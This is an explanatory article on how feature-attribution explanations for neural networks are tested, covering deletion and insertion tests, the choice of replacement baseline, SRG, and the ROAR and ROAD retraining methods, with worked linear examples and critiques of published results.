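If a label such as "[redacted]" replaces a sentence in a prompt, a chat model can treat the label as part of the message and comment on it. Suppose the model would give its original response with 80% probability, and replacing an irrelevant sentence with the label makes it start with a remark about missing text half the time. The probability of the original response falls to 40%, so the sentence seems to have contributed 40 percentage points. Deleting the sentence would avoid the label, but if the deleted text is a document that the question mentions, the model might still respond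 with a question about it.

A prompt also contains formatting tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Removing these could disrupt the whole conversation. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which explains models that reason about images, replaces words in the question with padding tokens but leaves the formatting tokens unchanged.

### Which output to measure

A classifier gives a probability for each class, but a chat model produces a whole text, so most of these methods save the original response and calculate its probability under the altered prompt. The probability of a long response is usually tiny because it is a product of many numbers below 1, so *DeltaTrace* adds the logarithms of the token probabilities instead.

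An analyst can also explain one statement in a response while holding the text before it fixed. This mostly avoids remarks about missing text, because the model has already begun its original answer. But the fixed text can contain the same information as the removed word. Suppose a model is given "The film was not good" and responds, "The reviewer disliked it, so I would skip it." Removing "not" may hardly affect the probability of "so I would skip it," because "The reviewer disliked it" is still there. Measuring the whole response would also include the effect of "not" on that first clause.

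When a model chooses between classes, the analyst can record whether removing the word changes the choice. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) uses the probability of such a flip, on the grounds that this is more robust than the change in predicted probability. The two measures can disagree. With two classes, a fall in the predicted class's probability from 51% to 49% flips the prediction, but a much larger fall from 99% to 55% does not.

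*llmSHAP* (2025) has the model write a new response to each altered prompt and measures its similarity to the original response. This captures what the model would write, but the score also depends on the similarity measure, which might rate "The film is good" and "The film is not good" as close. Responses can also vary at random, and the paper warns that some of the Shapley value's guarantees can then fail. For example, a sentence that has no effect on the model's output can get a nonzero score because two samples happened to differ. Averaging more samples per prompt reduces this error, but each sample requires another run of the model.

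## Testing explanations by removing features

Researchers rarely know the correct attribution for a trained network, and judging an attribution by eye is unreliable. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a network trained on images of handwritten digits in which the shade of grey in the top left corner encoded the answer. The network relied heavily on that corner, and expected gradients highlighted it. Most people would probably have preferred the output of an edge detector, which traced the digits but had no access to the network.

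Deletion and insertion tests replace human judgement with a calculation. *RISE* (2018) introduced them in this form, along with a new attribution method. A deletion test on a photograph has three steps:

1. Rank the pixels by their attribution scores.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels, then the next ones, and so on, running the model after each step.
3. Plot the probability of the original class against the share of pixels replaced, and measure the area under the curve.

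A small area means the probability fell quickly, which suggests the explanation found the pixels the model relies on. An insertion test starts with every pixel replaced and restores the top-ranked ones first, so a large area is better.

Both tests need something to put in place of the removed pixels, just as the explanations do.

### When the test and the explanation use the same replacement

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* tested baselines for integrated gradients on 1,000 correctly classified photographs. One deletion test replaced pixels with their mean, and another blurred them. Baselines taken from the training data or from uniform noise beat most of the others. The blurred baseline also did well, especially in the test that blurred pixels. The article leaves for future work whether uniform noise would have done even better in a test that replaced pixels with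 noise.

In a linear model, integrated gradients and Shapley values always get the best possible result if they use the same baseline as the test. Marginal Shapley values were certain to do best in Chen and colleagues' test on loans for the same reason. A matching baseline doesn't guarantee the best result in a deep network, but Covert and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits showed the same pattern.

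In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of replacement matters. They ranked over 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs and replacements that included zeros, average colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The deletion rankings changed so much with the replacement that, as they point out, someone could choose one to favour a particular method.

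They also tried to prove that the problem exists in linear models. According to their results, replacing features with zero favours gradient times input, which scores each feature by its weight times its value, while adding uniform noise between 0 and 1 favours the plain gradient, which scores each feature by its weight alone. For example, for the model $f = 10x_1 + 20x_2$ and the input $(1, 0.4)$, gradient times input gives scores of 10 and 8, so it removes feature 1 first, while the plain gradient gives 10 and 20, so it removes feature 2 first.

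| Replacement | Output without feature 1 | Output without feature 2 | Output without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| original value plus noise (average) | 23 | 28 | 33 |
| noise instead of the value (average) | 13 | 20 | 15 |

When removing a feature means setting it to zero, removing feature 1 first lowers the output most, as Picard and colleagues say. When it means adding noise, removing feature 2 first changes the output most, but it raises the output because the noise averages ½. A deletion test rewards low outputs, so the plain gradient's ranking gets the worst possible score, although they claim in their proposition that it gets the best. It would get the best score only if the test rewarded the size of the change.

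Their experiments also used noise differently from their proof. They replaced pixels with noise, as in the last row, which on average amounts to a baseline of ½. Their broader conclusion still holds despite these problems. For example, with the input $(0.6, 0.5)$, replacing values with zeros favours removing feature 2 first (an output of 6 against 10), while replacing them with noise favours removing feature 1 first (15 against 16).

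### Why insertion rankings look more stable

For the ResNet, Picard and colleagues found that insertion rankings changed much less than deletion rankings, but they don't consider this a good sign. At each step, they used the network's representations to measure the distance between the altered image and its nearest neighbour in the training data. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images close to it.

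Their explanation is that insertion starts from a very strange image, so the method that makes the image recognisable soonest tends to score best, almost regardless of the replacement. The insertion rankings were somewhat less stable for a vision transformer.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) had already preferred deletion because deletion starts from the real image. The paper also noted that RISE's spread-out maps do well on insertion, while its own sharper maps do best on deletion, so its preference favored its own method.

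The 80% figure needs some care because two methods are ranked by the gap between their curves, not by the area the curves have in common. A deletion curve is usually highest at the start, when the image is almost intact, so the early steps add a lot of area for every method. The differences that decide the ranking could still come from later steps, when the images are stranger.

### Removing information without making the image strange

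Picard and colleagues want a replacement to remove the information in a region while keeping the image close to the training data. They measured information removal by how far the network's raw class scores fell. Among the usual replacements, those that removed more information also moved images further from the training data. Some weren't even neutral, because the network confidently assigned a class to an image made entirely of the replacement.

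They reject infilling for these tests because an infiller can put back the evidence that the test is meant to remove, as with the tench. In one example, an infiller reconstructed much the same picture under two very different masks, so a random explanation and a more structured one would get similar deletion scores.

Their alternative comes from *feature visualisation*, a technique that searches for an image to which a network responds in a chosen way. Here the goal is an image that produces no activity in the network's second-to-last layer, so the final layer has only its built-in constants to work with. To keep the image fairly natural, they fix the strength $r$ of each spatial frequency at its average in the dataset and adjust only the phases $\varphi$, which determine where the patterns fall:

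$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_\varphi \bigl\| f_\ell\bigl(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\bigr) \bigr\|^2.$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns frequencies back into an image and $f_\ell$ is the network up to its second-to-last layer. Each network gets its own image, which is used for every photograph.

In their tests, this baseline removed more information for a given distance from the data. That is partly by design, because the search minimises the activity that produces the class scores. Picard and colleagues note that zero activity also limits the distance to the nearest training image. A pattern that produces no activity on its own might still produce some when it fills part of a photograph. The new baseline also doesn't remove the circularity, since integrated gradients could use the same image as its baseline and gain the same advantage.

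### Combining the two removal orders

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, tried to make the rankings less dependent on the replacement. Their *Symmetric Relevance Gain* (SRG) compares two removal orders:

$$\mathrm{SRG} = \text{area, least important first} - \text{area, most important first}.$$

Removing the least important pixels first produces the same images as an insertion test, in reverse order, so SRG is the insertion score minus the deletion score. If grey patches lower the output by the same amount wherever they are, both scores fall by the same amount and the subtraction cancels the effect. Blücher and colleagues report consistent rankings across 40 ways of removing pixels.

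Picard and colleagues disagree, because when they calculated SRG for 12 attribution methods with 10 replacements, the methods' rankings still depended on the replacement. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues didn't test replacements that remove a lot of information. Both findings could be right, because the two groups used different methods and replacements.

In the linear model, SRG still depends on the replacement. For the input $(0.6, 0.5)$, ranking feature 1 first gives an SRG of 6 − 10 = −4 with zeros and 16 − 15 = 1 with noise. The subtraction in SRG cancels damage that is the same for every feature, but here the replacement changes how much each feature matters relative to the other. SRG results from a single replacement, such as the image's mean pixel value in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based* (2024), therefore still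 depend on that choice.

### Removing pixels and training again

A fall in the output may come from lost information or from the strangeness of the altered image. Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the two with *remove and retrain*, or ROAR. (The Hooker who studied permutation importance is a different researcher.) It works as follows:

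1. Compute attributions for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with other shares. A larger fall in accuracy indicates a better explanation.

On ImageNet, replacing a randomly chosen 90% of the pixels in each image cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network retrained on images with the same share of pixels replaced reached 63.53%, so most of the original drop occurred because the first network had not been trained on such images.

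On three datasets, removing the pixels ranked highest by the plain gradient, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation (another gradient-based method) lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image, was also worse than random. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores before averaging, and VarGrad, which uses their variance.

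However, ROAR tests a new model, as leave-one-covariate-out does, and the new model can use a duplicate feature that the original ignored. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are identical and $f = x_1$, the correct scores $(1, 0)$ and the incorrect scores $(0, 1)$ both seem worthless, because accuracy stays the same whichever feature ROAR removes.

Sara Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend removing increasing shares of the features, because accuracy should drop sharply once the last duplicate is gone. Such a drop would show that the features are redundant, but not which of them the original model used.

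ROAR scores also depend on the shape of the removed region. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, altered attribution maps without using the model or the data, so the changes couldn't have added information about the model. ROAR scores often improved anyway, which the paper links to a bias towards blurry masks. Presumably a network can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not the middle of a large missing area.

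### What the shape of the hole gives away

Suppose a network is trained to classify whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation highlights the object, and ROAR paints over it in a flat colour before retraining the network. The retrained network can still classify every picture correctly from the position of the painted area, so the good explanation gets a bad score.

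This example comes from *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* by Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022). They measured the size of the problem on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by training a network only on the masks, which show where pixels were removed but contain none of the image. With masks from one attribution method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given complete photographs.

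They describe the leak with mutual information. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after replacement, then

$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid x').$$

The left side largely determines the retrained network's accuracy. The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels provide beyond the mask, which the test should measure. The second is the information the mask provides. The third cancels the second if the mask can't be inferred from the altered image.

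In the left-or-right example, suppose the background reveals nothing and both sides are equally likely. With a flat colour, the terms sum to 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is enough to answer correctly every time. With a replacement that hides the mask completely, they sum to 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

Rong and colleagues therefore replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours have weights of 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If neighbouring pixels are missing too, the method solves for all the missing values together.

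They compared rankings of eight attribution methods, using rank correlation, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation.

| Comparison | Flat colour | Neighbours plus noise |
|---|---|---|
| most against least important first, retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| most against least important first, not retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| retrained against not retrained, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
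| retrained against not retrained, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining now made little difference to the rankings, so the resulting test, *remove and debias* (ROAD), omits it. ROAD took 33 seconds for one attribution method, while ROAR took over an hour.

Agreement between versions of a test doesn't show that their shared ranking is right. ROAD's replacement can restore scattered pixels almost perfectly but not the middle of a large area, which may be why Song and colleagues found that ROAD also scores blurry masks higher.

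### Evidence left behind by negative scores

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) offers another reason why good explanations might fail ROAR. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores, so features with large negative scores stay in the image, even though they can be very informative.

A feature that supports the correct class can still have a negative attribution score. Suppose part of a photograph adds 1 to a network's raw score for "kite" and 2 to its raw score for "parachute." If these are the only classes, the probability of "kite" falls, so that part gets a negative attribution score. In Cai and colleagues' photograph of a kite, pixels like these still showed the object after ROAR had removed 90% of the image.

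Results from Sara Hooker and colleagues partly support this explanation. When they squared the scores of the three basic methods, which moves large negative scores to the top of the ranking, the methods went from worse than random to slightly better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared did far better, so the signs of the scores can't be the full explanation.

Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top-ranked features, removing the rest and then retraining. Sara Hooker and colleagues had already tried this, but found that the test hardly distinguished between explanation methods. Cai and colleagues also propose retraining only the network's final layer, to save time and stay closer to the original model. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this version was about 100 times faster than full retraining.

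They combined this version with one that removes features in order of absolute score, and measured the area between the two accuracy curves, where a larger area is better.

| Data and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 26.01 | 39.48 | 72.48 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | −1.44 | 5.24 | 20.03 |
| STL10, EfficientNet | −0.41 | 0.92 | 21.67 |
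| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2.84 | 9.58 | 21.50 |
| ImageNet, Swin transformer | −5.02 | 14.43 | 3.31 |

Cai and colleagues treat the order in the first three rows as evidence that their tests work, because theory led them to expect integrated gradients to do best. But matching that expectation is weak evidence for tests meant to find out which method is best. The tests also replaced removed features with the same baseline that integrated gradients used, which may have favored it over the two methods without a baseline.

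They defend the match by arguing that an explanation makes sense only relative to its baseline, so testing it with another replacement would introduce a bias. That is a good reason to test a single explanation with its own baseline, but it doesn't make the comparison with other methods neutral. If every method were tested with its own replacement, the scores would come from different tests.

Integrated gradients did little better than random on the Swin transformer, so that result is harder to attribute to a favourable replacement. Cai and colleagues suggest that the straight path from baseline to input may be the cause. For $f = (x_1 - x_2)^2$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 1)$, the output is zero all along the path, so both features score zero. Yet replacing either feature alone with its baseline value raises the output to 1.
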